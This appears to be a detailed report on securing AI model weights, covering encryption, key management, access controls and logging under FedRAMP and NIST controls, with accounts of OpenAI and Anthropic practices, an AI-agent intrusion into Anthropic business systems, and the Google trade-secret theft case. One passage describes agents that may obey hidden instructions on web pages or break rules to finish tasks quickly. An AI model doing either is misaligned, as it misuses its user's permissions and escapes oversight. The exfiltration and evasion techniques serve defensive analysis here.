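Drive encryption mainly protects against theft and careless disposal. A running drive decrypts any data the computer reads, so an administrator logged in to that computer sees readable files. Google uses drive encryption as a second layer beneath its storage encryption, with separate keys.

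When the storage service encrypts the checkpoint, an administrator who copies the service's raw data gets only encrypted files. But the provider's software handles the unencrypted data key and checkpoint on every request, so the developer has to trust that software and the people who can change it.

Client-side encryption removes most of that dependence. With the S3 Encryption Client, AWS software that runs on the customer's machines, the training cluster encrypts each file with a data key and wraps that key under a key the developer provides. S3 receives only the encrypted file and the wrapped data key. But the developer's own engineers become responsible for the nonces, and every program that loads a checkpoint has to be able to decrypt it. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. If one processor core encrypts 4 gigabytes per second, 32 cores can encrypt the whole checkpoint in about 16 seconds.

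None of these options stops someone with a stolen account that has all the necessary permissions. Downloading a file encrypted under a KMS key requires permission to read the file and permission to decrypt with the key (kms:Decrypt in AWS). If the account has both, S3 obtains the data key, decrypts the file and delivers readable weights, so the thief never has to handle a key.

SC-28 therefore depends on AC-3. If a company gives the same 2,000 employees permission to read the checkpoint and to use its encryption key, the second permission adds no protection against a stolen login.

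Restricting who can use the encryption key adds protection when fewer people can use the key than can read the bucket, or when someone misconfigures access to the bucket. If an engineer accidentally made the bucket public, S3 under its default encryption would decrypt the checkpoint for anyone who requested it. With a KMS key, S3 would reject requests not signed with valid credentials, and a stranger's credentials would not have permission to use the key. To guard against uploads falling back to default encryption, the developer can set a bucket policy that rejects any upload that does not specify a KMS key.

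Training jobs complicate this separation. They usually upload large files to S3 in several parts, and AWS requires permission both to generate data keys and to decrypt (kms:Decrypt) for these uploads. A job that only needs to write checkpoints can therefore also decrypt with the key, so the developer has to use storage permissions to limit what the job can read.

### Separating control of keys and storage

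The default KMS key in an AWS account works only within that account. The developer writes the access policy for a customer-managed key and can let other accounts use it. The security team can therefore hold the key in one account while the research team manages the bucket in another. Storage administrators can then move or delete the files but not read them, and key administrators can disable the key without having access to the files.

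The arrangement is weaker if one key administrator can edit the key's policy alone. That person could grant a colleague in the storage team permission to decrypt, and the two could then copy the model. Requiring a second person to approve policy changes would make this harder, as would alerting a separate team to every change.

A developer that doesn't want the cloud provider to hold the key-encryption key can keep it elsewhere. AWS supports external key stores, and Google Cloud offers externally managed keys, customer-supplied keys, and client-side encryption. An external key store on the developer's premises could also meet SC-12(6), the optional enhancement on physical control of keys.

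External keys let a developer cut off decryption without the provider's cooperation. If the developer suspects an intruder has entered its cloud account, it can switch off its key device, and S3 won't be able to unwrap any more data keys. But S3 still receives the plaintext data key each time it serves a file, so an external key store doesn't hide the weights from the provider during decryption. The developer must also keep the keys available, because if its key device fails during a busy period, new servers can't load the model.

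### Changing and destroying keys

"Rotating" a key can mean several operations, with very different costs:

- **Replacing the key-encryption key:** the key service wraps new data keys under the new version and keeps the old version to unwrap existing ones. The stored files do not change.
- **Rewrapping:** the key service unwraps the 400 data keys and wraps them again under the new version. This involves only 12.8 kilobytes of keys.
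- **Re-encrypting:** a server reads all 2 terabytes, encrypts them under new data keys and writes them back. At 10 gigabits per second, each direction takes about 27 minutes.

Google Cloud automatically replaces the active encryption key and keeps older keys for decryption. TechTarget's *AWS Key Management Service (AWS KMS)* lists being able to re-encrypt only the data keys as an advantage of envelope encryption. A security policy that just calls for "annual key rotation" might mean either of these operations or re-encrypting the checkpoint itself, so a developer should specify which one when it fills in SC-12.

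The right choice after an incident depends on what the attacker obtained. If the attacker copied the encrypted files and their wrapped keys but never used the key-encryption key, the developer can rewrap its data keys under a new key-encryption key and destroy the old one, which leaves the attacker's copy unreadable. If the attacker obtained plain data keys but not the files, rewrapping doesn't help, and the developer has to re-encrypt the files with new data keys and delete the old versions. If the attacker has both the files and the plain data keys, they already have the model, and changing the keys doesn't help.

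A developer can also erase a retired checkpoint by deleting the key-encryption key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies on backup systems that are hard to search. This is much quicker than finding and overwriting 2 terabytes in several data centres. AWS lets customers schedule key deletions.

Deleting an encryption key to erase a checkpoint also erases everything else that key protects, so a separate key-encryption key for each model is safer than one for all the company's checkpoints. The cloud provider's default keys are unsuitable. Google's, for example, typically protect several customers' data, and Google keeps them recoverable indefinitely. Deleting a key also doesn't affect unencrypted copies of the checkpoint, or data keys that someone has already unwrapped and saved.

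An intruder could also sabotage a model by deleting its only key, which can destroy the model without touching the 2-terabyte file. SC-12(1), which FedRAMP requires in Class D, calls for information to remain available if users lose their keys. As a precaution, the developer could keep a second copy of the checkpoint offline, encrypted under a different key, which would also implement SC-28(2). The developer would then have to remember this copy when it retires the model.

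### Copies outside the bucket

S3's encryption does not protect the file after delivery. The receiving server holds readable weights, and anything it writes to disk needs its own protection.

A server that answers customers often keeps a copy of the model on its local drive so that it can restart quickly. If 100 groups of servers each do this, the company has 100 more copies, none covered by the permissions on the bucket. Each server can encrypt its copy with a random key that it generates at startup and keeps only in memory. The copy becomes unreadable when the power goes off, because the key is lost, but an intruder can still read it while the server is running.

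Other copies are easier to miss. An engineer converting the model to a smaller format may leave a readable version in a temporary folder. A crashing program may save its memory, including part of the weights, to a diagnostic file. A researcher may download an early checkpoint to a laptop and forget about it, while the company's backup software copies the laptop every night.

Backups need to be encrypted and to have an owner. Google Cloud keeps data encrypted throughout its backup process and also encrypts most backup files with another data key. This helps protect the copies Google makes of customers' stored data, but not an unencrypted file that a customer's own backup program sends elsewhere. RAND's recommendations to back up weights regularly and to store them only on secure servers are in tension, since every backup is another copy to protect. A developer can reconcile them by listing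 each permitted location under SC-28(1) and searching other systems for files that look like checkpoints.

### Validated modules and quantum computers

FedRAMP's SC-13 rules rely on the US standard for validating cryptographic modules, which is changing from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3. Under the schedule in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list on 22 September 2026.

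A developer doesn't need to re-encrypt its checkpoints because of the move. AES works the same way under both standards, so files that older modules encrypted are no weaker than before. NIST describes few major changes in the technical requirements, and it still supports buying and using modules on the historical list for existing systems.

FedRAMP's rule for Class D is stricter and requires "active validations" for modules that protect federal customer data. A module with only a historical certificate does not appear to qualify, even in a system where NIST would accept it. The provider also has to check more than one module, because the HSM wraps the data key and separate software encrypts the file. AWS says its HSMs meet FIPS 140-3 at Security Level 3. In May 2024, Google was using a FIPS 140-2 module for stored data, which is the kind of module the change affects.

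Validation shows that a laboratory tested an implementation. Unvalidated encryption may still be secure, but the lack of validation can decide whether a system complies. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* told federal agencies in 2020 that NIST views unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection, as if the data were unencrypted.

Quantum computers and advances in mathematics mainly threaten public-key cryptography, in which one key is public and a related key is secret. Public-key methods include RSA, elliptic-curve methods and the lattice-based methods intended to replace them. The stored checkpoint relies on AES instead, both to encrypt the files and to wrap the data keys inside KMS. Google says AES remains resistant to quantum attacks even with 128-bit keys. A new attack on lattices or RSA would therefore not by itself let someone decrypt the files in S3 or unwrap the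 data keys stored beside them.

AWS does use public-key cryptography at other points. For example, RSA can protect a key that a customer generates elsewhere and imports into KMS. The HSM decrypts the imported key, then encrypts it again with AES-GCM for storage. An attacker who recorded the import and later broke RSA could recover the key, use it to decrypt any stolen data keys, and then use those to decrypt any stolen files.

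The encrypted connections that carry the checkpoint also use public-key methods to agree on a temporary key. An attacker could record all 2 terabytes in transit and wait for a way to break that key agreement, without needing any of the storage keys. The recording would then reveal readable weights if S3 encrypts the checkpoint, but only the encrypted file if the developer uses client-side encryption. A developer worried about future attacks should therefore start with network connections and key imports, and has less reason to re-encrypt stored files. AWS says it also uses elliptic-curve signatures to authenticate commands within KMS, so an attack on those signatures could matter even though the wrapping uses AES.

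### Weights in memory

SC-28 no longer covers the weights once a server has decrypted them and loaded them into memory. An intruder who controls an ordinary server can copy the weights from memory, however carefully the developer has managed the keys for the stored copy.

Confidential computing is meant to close part of this gap. The hardware creates a protected area that neither the machine's operator nor its main operating system can read. On current AI servers, this area spans the processor and the accelerator, which encrypt the data passing between them.

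The developer also uses attestation to check that it is sending the key to such an area and not to an ordinary program. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs a report of the measurements with a key built in by the manufacturer. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved software. If they match, the service sends the data key in a form that only the protected area can open, and the software inside decrypts the checkpoint there.

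If the key service releases data keys only to approved inference software, an engineer's stolen login is not enough to decrypt the checkpoint on a laptop. The full benefit requires client-side encryption, because otherwise S3 decrypts the file before it reaches the protected area. The list of approved software becomes as sensitive as the key, because anyone who can add a program to it can add one that copies the weights.

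The extra encryption takes time, mostly when data moves between the processor and the accelerators. If a model fits in accelerator memory, much of this delay occurs once, when the model loads, and afterwards mainly prompts and answers cross that link. Training moves more data and could slow down more. A large model also sends intermediate results between accelerators, such as the 25 needed for the example. Those links need protection too, so a benchmark on a single chip is a poor predictor of the overall slowdown.

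Current products leave significant gaps. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out draft requirements for protecting AI systems against the most capable states in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They note that on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on the protected area in the main processor. A flaw in the processor could therefore expose weights held in the accelerator. The draft calls for accelerators that can independently deny the host machine access and store keys in their own hardware.

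Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial confidential computing is also not designed to resist physical attacks. Researchers have demonstrated attacks using equipment placed between a processor and its memory chips, and some of these attacks recovered the secret keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine appear genuine and get the data key from the key service. A developer renting servers must therefore still trust the data centre's guards and technicians.

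Approved software can also leak weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which an attacker gets data out by combining operations that are each authorized. For example, one approved routine might copy a block of weights into a working area, and another might send that area's contents to a customer as output. Attestation would confirm that both routines were genuine. The draft suggests two remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a research design in which the accelerator's firmware also verifies the sequence of tasks. The other is to restrict the accelerator to combined routines that the developer has checked for leaks, both individually and together.

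## Access to weights at OpenAI and Anthropic: permissions and multi-factor login under AC-3

Even when weights are encrypted, the developer must decide who may decrypt them. AC-3 requires the system to enforce whatever the developer decides. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published parts of their access policies. Both require more than one person to agree before an employee gets access to weights, and in both cases the permission expires. Neither company appears to have published its full policy or the number of employees who can request access.

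### What the companies have published

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the clusters, built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the company then trained its models. Staff requested access through an internal service called AccessManager, which sent each request to the approvers named in that resource's policy. Storage that held model weights required "multi-party approval", and the permission expired after a set period unless someone renewed it. AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles so that people would stop requesting broad ones. The person making the request could catch a wrong suggestion, as could a human approver if the policy required one.

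In its 2024 account, OpenAI introduces its list of protections for weights with the words "These measures may include", so the list is not a firm commitment. OpenAI also allows exceptions to its security rules when research needs them, provided that other controls compensate.

Anthropic published more detail in May 2025, when it activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). By Anthropic's count, the set includes more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Permissions also depend on the employee's role and the context of the request.

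In the same report, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats ASL-3 is meant to stop, and defines them as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. The definition therefore covers everyone who can use the two-party system. The system may still deter some of them, but Anthropic's stated reason for it is that an attacker who takes over one account is less likely to reach the weights.

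OpenAI's more recent statements are shorter. On 28 May, OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit California's and the EU's rules on advanced AI. The framework lists encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls for unreleased weights, with multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging as examples of access controls. That one entry covers the subject matter of SC-28, IA-2, AC-3(2) and AU-12 without citing them. It does not specify whether a second person must approve access to a released model's weights, which may be just as valuable to a thief.

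In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes to the research clusters that followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at that level during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Among other changes, OpenAI reduced "standing privileges", permissions that last until someone removes them. Some had evidently remained despite the expiring permissions of 2024, although they may have belonged to software rather than staff.

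Anthropic has since issued version 3 of the policy behind ASL-3, so the 2025 report may not describe its current systems. When it announced the new version, Anthropic said that language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023 and can now run code and take many steps on their own. This also changes the access problem, because a model that runs code inside the company needs its own permissions.

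Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to publish a report with each frontier release, including an overview of how it secures the weights against external and internal threats. Meta may remove trade secrets from these reports. It also releases some models' weights to the public, and access rules cannot protect those weights after release.

These descriptions come from the companies themselves. Outsiders have checked some of what they describe, but the companies have published little about the results. OpenAI hired a security consultancy to attack its research environment but published neither the firm's name nor its findings. Anthropic reports that outside auditors made "important suggestions" about its first ASL-3 design but doesn't list them. Both companies also cite SOC 2 audits and certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.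 An auditor examines only the systems that the company puts in scope. In 2024 OpenAI was still "exploring compliance regimes" for its research clusters, which suggests that its certificates at the time did not verify its access controls for weights.

Anthropic names SP 800-53 among the standards its security program incorporates, but it doesn't say which controls it adopted or what values it chose where a control leaves them to the organization. An outsider can therefore recognise something like AC-3(2) in Anthropic's description but can't check whether the system meets the control's requirements. No independent test of either company's approval system appears to be public.

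### From login to open file

Suppose a researcher wants to read the example 2-terabyte checkpoint. Her request passes through three steps:

1. The login system establishes who she is (authentication).
2. A policy service compares her identity, the file and the action with the company's rules, and answers yes or no (the policy decision point).
3. The storage service delivers the file or refuses (the policy enforcement point).

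IA-2 covers verifying a user's identity. The company's own policy determines what that user may access, though AC-6 calls for narrow permissions. AC-3 covers enforcing those permissions. In OpenAI's 2024 design, AccessManager and the human approvers decided whether to grant access, and Azure checked the resulting permission when someone tried to open the storage.

The steps can fail separately. A company might have excellent login and careful approvers but leave open a second route to the file. For example, a storage administrator who can edit the permission list directly can bypass the policy service. A backup server has its own enforcement point, which may follow older rules or none. An assessor testing AC-3 for weights should list every route to the file and try each one, including the administrator's console.

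Delay in withdrawing permission is another weak spot. If the storage service caches approvals for an hour to save time, an employee who loses her permission at noon can keep reading the weights until one o'clock. NIST's catalogue has an optional enhancement, AC-3(8), that lets an organization set how quickly a withdrawn permission takes effect.

### One request under three kinds of permission

The researcher is testing whether the model could help someone break into computer systems. She needs the weights because her test examines the model's internal activity, which she can't do just by sending it prompts. The test will take about six hours on the evaluation cluster.

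Under role-based access control, the company attaches permissions to jobs. Anyone in its "evaluation researcher" role can read checkpoints. This is easy to audit, because a list of the 60 people in the role is also a list of the people who can read the files. But all 60 can read every checkpoint at any hour, even when none of them is running a test.

Attribute-based access control grants or refuses access based on facts about the person, the file and the circumstances. A rule might let a researcher read a checkpoint only if her project matches the checkpoint's label and the request comes from a machine in the evaluation cluster. The same researcher would be refused on her laptop. These rules are complex to audit, because finding out who can read a file requires working through every combination of attributes. Anyone who can change a label can also open a checkpoint by relabelling it.

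With time-limited permission, a researcher starts with no access. She requests eight hours, gives a reason, and loses the permission when the time is up. If 12 researchers each receive eight hours a week, the company has 96 person-hours of access that week. The 60-person role gives 10,080, because its access never expires. An attacker who steals a random researcher's account at a random moment is therefore about 100 times less likely to already have access to the checkpoint. However, the attacker can still file a request in the researcher's name, and any copy made during the eight hours remains after the permission expires.

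| Permission | Her request from the cluster | Her request from a laptop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | Allowed | Allowed | Every holder can read at any time |
| Attribute-based | Allowed if the labels match | Refused | Wrong or altered labels |
| Time-limited | Allowed for eight hours after approval | Depends on the terms of the approval | A stolen account can ask too |

Roles, attributes and time limits work well together as access controls. An employee's role can determine whether she may request access to the weights, attributes can determine where she may use them, and a time limit can determine how long her access lasts. Anthropic describes such a combination for its staff. OpenAI describes roles and time limits, along with checks on suspicious logins.

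FedRAMP requires less. AC-2(7) requires a role-based or attribute-based scheme for privileged accounts, with monitoring of who holds which role, but it applies only in Classes C and D. "Privileged" usually means administrators, so a provider could reasonably leave out the researcher's account, even though she can read the company's most valuable file. NIST also offers two optional enhancements of AC-3 itself, AC-3(7) for role-based control and AC-3(13) for attribute-based control, which a developer can apply to checkpoints by name.

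### What multi-factor login can and cannot do

NIST places multi-factor login under IA-2 rather than AC-3 because login verifies a researcher's identity, while AC-3 governs what the researcher may open. If login misidentifies the user, the system will apply the wrong person's permissions even when AC-3 is implemented correctly.

A second factor stops an attacker who has only a user's password, but a fake login page can defeat a six-digit code from a phone. The user types the password and code into the fake page, and the attacker's software enters both on the real page within seconds to log the attacker in. Approving a prompt on a phone has the same flaw, because the user expects a prompt while logging in.

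A hardware security key blocks this relay. When she registers it, the key creates a secret for the real site's web address. At login the site sends a random challenge, and her browser passes it to the key along with the address on screen. The key signs the challenge only if it was registered for that address, so a fake page gets no usable answer. She also can't be tricked into reading the secret aloud, because she never sees it. This is why FedRAMP requires phishing-resistant methods, and why Anthropic's use of physical keys is a stronger claim than OpenAI's "multi-factor authentication", a term that also covers six-digit codes.

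The protection covers only the login. Afterwards the system gives her browser a session token, a piece of data that shows she has logged in, so that she doesn't have to touch the key for each of the 400 pieces. On many systems, anyone who presents the token gets her access, so a thief who copies it using malicious software on her laptop needs neither her password nor her key.

Short-lived tokens offer limited protection when the connection is fast. At 10 gigabits per second, someone could copy 225 of the 400 pieces before a 15-minute token expires. At 100 megabits per second, they could copy only nine in an hour, which is one reason developers also limit outgoing bandwidth. AC-12, which requires systems to end sessions automatically under conditions the organization chooses, applies from Class C. Limits on simultaneous sessions (AC-10) and on the circumstances in which an account may be used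 (AC-2(11)) apply only in Class D.

A better defence is to bind the token to the device. The laptop keeps a private key in a security chip, and each request must carry a fresh signature from that chip, so a copied token fails on another machine. The attacker would have to work through the infected laptop. Under IA-11, the control on re-authentication, the company can also require users to touch their security key again just before they read weights.

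These checks don't stop a researcher who steals the weights herself, because her login is genuine, her token is on the right laptop and her request comes from the right cluster. Protection then depends on how much the policy lets her open, whether someone else has to approve her access, and whether anyone notices what she is doing. In Classes C and D, AC-2(13) requires the provider to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals within a set time of discovering the risk, so it helps only after someone has discovered it.

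### Reads with nobody at the keyboard

Software reads the weights far more often than people do, and when 1,000 servers restart together, nobody is there to touch a security key for each one. The multi-factor rules in IA-2 apply to users' accounts. NIST has a separate control, IA-9, for identifying services and applications, but does not include it in any of its own baselines.

The old solution was to store a password or access key in each program's configuration file. Such a secret might work for years from any machine, and an engineer could copy it without meaning any harm. An intruder who found it would have the server's permissions without going through the checks required for a human login.

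Workload identity replaces the permanent secret with evidence about where the program is running. OpenAI's research clusters use Kubernetes, a system that assigns jobs to machines, and a typical arrangement on such a cluster works like this:

1. Kubernetes starts a job and hands it a signed token that names the job's account and expires in, say, an hour.
2. The job presents the token to the cloud provider's identity service.
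3. The identity service checks the signature, looks up what that account may do, and returns temporary credentials for the storage.
4. The job reads the checkpoint and gets a fresh token before the old one expires.

The cluster's signature protects a job's account much as a security key protects a person's, because an outsider who knows the account's name can't forge the signature. Stricter systems also check which software is running before they release a decryption key. An intruder inside the job could still copy the token and use it until it expires, so the identity service should also reject requests from outside the cluster's network.

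Anyone who can start a job under an account that reads weights can in effect read the weights, by submitting a program that copies them. The 60 researchers could reach the storage this way even if they had no permission on it. So a company has to control who can submit jobs and who can change the code they run. OpenAI limited secrets to authorized users and workloads in 2024, and required multi-party approval before anyone merged code into the branch that deployed its infrastructure. Anthropic required extra reviews for some changes and cryptographic signatures on code contributions. Both companies list these as software development measures, but they are also the closest equivalent to a second approver for machine accounts.

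Training and serving require access to the weights for different lengths of time. A training job may run for months, so its access has to be renewable and should end with the job. A server that handles customer requests reads its checkpoint once, when it starts, and then keeps the weights in memory. The company could withdraw the server's read permission after loading and treat any later attempt to read the checkpoint as a sign of trouble.

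Permissions are harder to set for AI agents because nobody knows beforehand exactly what they will do. Suppose the researcher asks an agent to run her evaluation overnight and lets it use her login. The agent can then do everything she can, and the logs will record its actions under her name. If it reads a web page containing hidden instructions, it may follow them using her permissions. It may also break a rule because that is the quickest way to finish the task.

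Giving the agent its own identity limits the damage, because the policy service can then allow only what both the researcher and the agent have permission to do. An agent cleared for one checkpoint can't open the other ten that the researcher can. NHI Mgmt Group, a trade publisher on machine identities, recommends separate identities for agents and access that lasts only for the task. OpenAI lists agent identity, sandboxing (isolation from other systems) and automatic review among its measures for agents that run for long periods.

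Two FedRAMP controls partly address this problem. Starting in Class C, AC-6 applies least privilege to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users." In Class D, AC-6(8) prevents software from running with higher privileges than the person who started it, unless the provider has documented an exception. Neither control would stop the overnight agent from using all of the researcher's privileges.

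OpenAI tightened its rules for agents in 2026. It now requires stronger isolation for any research job that runs code written by a model, and has designed its networks so that one compromised job does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal systems. It also monitors tool use by its most capable models during training and evaluation. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after this monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, its teams have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the work. Copying the example checkpoint takes 27 minutes on a fast link, so a theft could be complete before the alert, and OpenAI would have to rely on permissions and network rules to prevent it.

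### Approval by two people

AC-3(2), the enhancement on dual authorization, has a blank for the commands or actions that need two people. In a weak version, a colleague writes "approved" on a support ticket and an administrator then opens the storage. The administrator could have opened it without the ticket, so the second person is only a custom. A system that enforces the rule might work as follows:

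1. The researcher logs in with her security key and requests a particular checkpoint, for eight hours, on a named cluster, with a reason.
2. The approval service notifies people who may approve, and excludes her.
3. An approver logs in with a separate security key and signs that exact request.
4. The approval service checks that two different people took part, then issues a temporary credential limited to what they agreed.
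5. The storage service accepts credentials from the approval service and from nowhere else.

Binding the signature to the exact request prevents her from getting approval for a small early checkpoint and using it to open the flagship model. The last step matters more, since anyone with another way in could skip the first four. As with the policy on an encryption key, changes to the approval service's own rules should also need two people, or one administrator could name a friend as approver. For the most sensitive actions, a developer can enforce the requirement in hardware, with an HSM that uses a key only after, say, two of five named people have presented their own tokens.

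Companies also keep emergency access routes in case a training run fails overnight, when no approver is available. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks. Most companies would probably have to list the same task.

Two people can approve either a period of access or a specific act. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe approving access for a period. Once it begins, the researcher can open the file, and neither company describes requiring a second person for what she does next. AC-3(2) could instead apply to the act, so that she could read the weights on the cluster with one approval but would need another to copy them anywhere else. Requiring approval for copying addresses theft more directly and would rarely interrupt her, because an evaluation seldom requires a copy outside the cluster.

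How much time researchers lose depends mostly on how often they have to ask for access. Suppose the company gets 40 requests a week, each requiring a 20-minute wait and three minutes of an approver's attention. Researchers would wait about 13 hours a week and approvers would spend two, which is trivial for a company with 2,000 employees. If 500 researchers each had to ask twice a day, approvers would spend 50 hours a day on requests and would soon stop reading them.

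Dual authorization usually weakens as approvers get used to approving requests. An approver who has seen 200 honest requests for "evaluation" will probably approve the next one, even if it comes from an attacker who is using a stolen account and gives the same reason. If approvers accept 19 of every 20 false requests, requiring a second person reduces the attacker's chance of success by only 5 percent. Approvers can judge a request better if it shows the destination and the amount of data. The security team can also send occasional false requests to test whether approvers refuse them.

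A smaller group of approvers is safer but slower. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking over any given account, independently of the others, the chance of taking over both the researcher's account and one particular approver's is 1 in 10,000. If any of 30 people can approve, the chance of taking over at least one of their accounts is about 26 percent, and the combined chance rises to about 1 in 380. Both figures are optimistic because the risks are not independent in practice. The same malware may infect a whole team's laptops.

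Two people who collude can defeat two-person approval, since together they can satisfy every technical check. Rotating approvers, as NIST suggests, makes collusion harder to arrange in advance, and so does choosing the approver from another team. FedRAMP's control on separation of duties, AC-5, requires a provider in Class C or D to divide duties among people so that, for instance, the person who grants permissions is not the one who uses them. It is not a substitute for two-person approval, because each person can still act alone within their own duty.

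### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, outsiders got into some of Anthropic's systems, though not the ones that hold weights. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, had found paths into the company's sales, human resources and IT systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the agents exploited vulnerabilities in business software that Anthropic used. It also linked Cathedral to DOGE, the government cost-cutting effort that Musk once led. Musk's xAI competes with Anthropic, which is a reason to read Cathedral's claims with some care, but not to dismiss them.

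Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) states that the agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that the agents reached some data in its sales, human resources and IT systems. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary, lists meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages.

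Anthropic said the agents did not access model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to AiSeek, Anthropic also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off the access the same day. Nobody outside the two companies appears to have confirmed either account in detail.

The incident is only weak evidence that the barrier between Anthropic's offices and its weights works, because the public accounts do not establish that Cathedral's agents tried to cross it. The separation passed a real test if they attacked it and failed, but they may have stopped once they had pay details and internal messages, in which case we can learn little about the barrier from the incident.

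The intrusion shows why securing employee login is not enough. An employee may need a hardware key to open the sales system, while another company's software connects to the same system with a stored credential and no person present. A flaw in that software can give an attacker the same access without the employee's key. AC-3 enforcement would be working as intended when it allowed the connection, because the company had approved the software. An inventory of who can reach weights should therefore include every outside product connected to the cluster, and preferably there should be none.

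An attacker can also use office systems to help get the weights later. Internal messages may reveal who approves requests and how researchers word them, and they sometimes contain passwords. IT systems could be even more dangerous if they manage employees' laptops, since an intruder might install software through them on the laptop of someone with access to weights. There is no public evidence that Cathedral's agents found anything of this kind.

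FedRAMP's closest control is AC-4(21), which requires providers in Classes C and D to separate information flows logically or physically but lets them choose which ones. A developer could choose the flow between office systems and the weight cluster, then look for anything the two share, such as a login system, laptops, administrators or a chat tool that carries approval requests. To test the separation, it could give a hired attacker a working employee account and a foothold in the office network, then ask the attacker to steal one 5-gigabyte piece of a dummy checkpoint.

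## The theft of Google's AI trade secrets and what logs must record under AU-12

Encryption and access rules do little to prevent theft by an employee who already has permission to open the files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, had that permission when he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. Google logged such transfers but did not discover the main uploads until 29 December 2023, 19 months after the first, when a tip led its investigators to search his activity history.

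The files described the chips, machines and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its models. They did not contain model weights, so a rival could use them to design a similar data centre but not to run Google's Gemini model. The case still matters for weights because a developer would rely on the same kinds of log to catch an insider who copied a checkpoint.

### What Ding took and how he took it

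The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) divides the allegedly stolen secrets into seven categories, which cover Google's custom AI chips, its systems built around another company's graphics chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. It alleges a larger theft than the department's *Indictment* (2024), which listed four counts and more than 500 files. By 2026 the government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

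Ding's job authorised him to read about the data centres. He copied material from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his Google laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Eslinger (2026), in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, reported a Google security manager's testimony that the cutting and pasting removed information identifying Google as the author, and so evaded the company's security systems.

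The indictment gives these dates:

- **21 May 2022:** Ding makes his first upload.
- **29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023:** he is in China, where he helps a startup raise money.
- **2 May 2023:** he makes his last upload to the first personal account.
- **24 November 2023:** he pitches his own company to investors in Beijing.
- **2 December 2023:** still in China, he uploads more files to a second personal account, and Google detects it.
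- **8 December 2023:** a Google investigator questions him.
- **26 December 2023:** he resigns.
- **29 December 2023:** Google learns of the Beijing pitch, suspends his access, searches his activity history and finds the earlier uploads.

The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy, reported from the trial that the upload on 2 December contained 66 files. Some held information about Google employees, so security staff suspected that Ding might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On a video call at 1 a.m. Beijing time, Ding denied looking for another job. He signed an affidavit that he had deleted all non-public Google information in his possession, and the investigator closed the case.

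Ding still had the earlier files. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He must have done this after he signed the affidavit.

Ding had also faked his presence in California. On 4, 6 and 8 December, another employee scanned his badge at the entrance to his Google building while Ding was in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm (3)* (2026) identifies the helper as one of Ding's former interns. Google found out on 29 December, when its investigators watched the security camera footage.

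In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is trade secret theft intended to benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI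 trade-secret theft*.

### Whether Google recorded the right events

Under AU-2, an organization chooses which types of event to log. Google logged file transfers to outside services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, which was a good choice in one important respect. Prosecutors did not state in the indictment whether Google also logged the earlier step, when Ding pasted text from an internal document into a note. A record of the pasting could have been more useful than a record of the transfer, because the system could still identify the source document at that point.

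AU-3 governs what each record contains. The Wire China reported that when Google's investigators finally read the upload records, they found many file names that matched internal codenames for the company's most advanced chips. The records therefore contained enough to recognise the theft, but they described PDF files Ding had made himself and apparently had no link to the original documents. A record can name the object correctly, as AU-3 requires, without showing what the object contains.

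An insider could similarly disguise a checkpoint by converting it to another format, renaming it, or compressing and encrypting it before sending it out. A monitoring system that recognises checkpoints by name or by their first few bytes would miss the disguised file.

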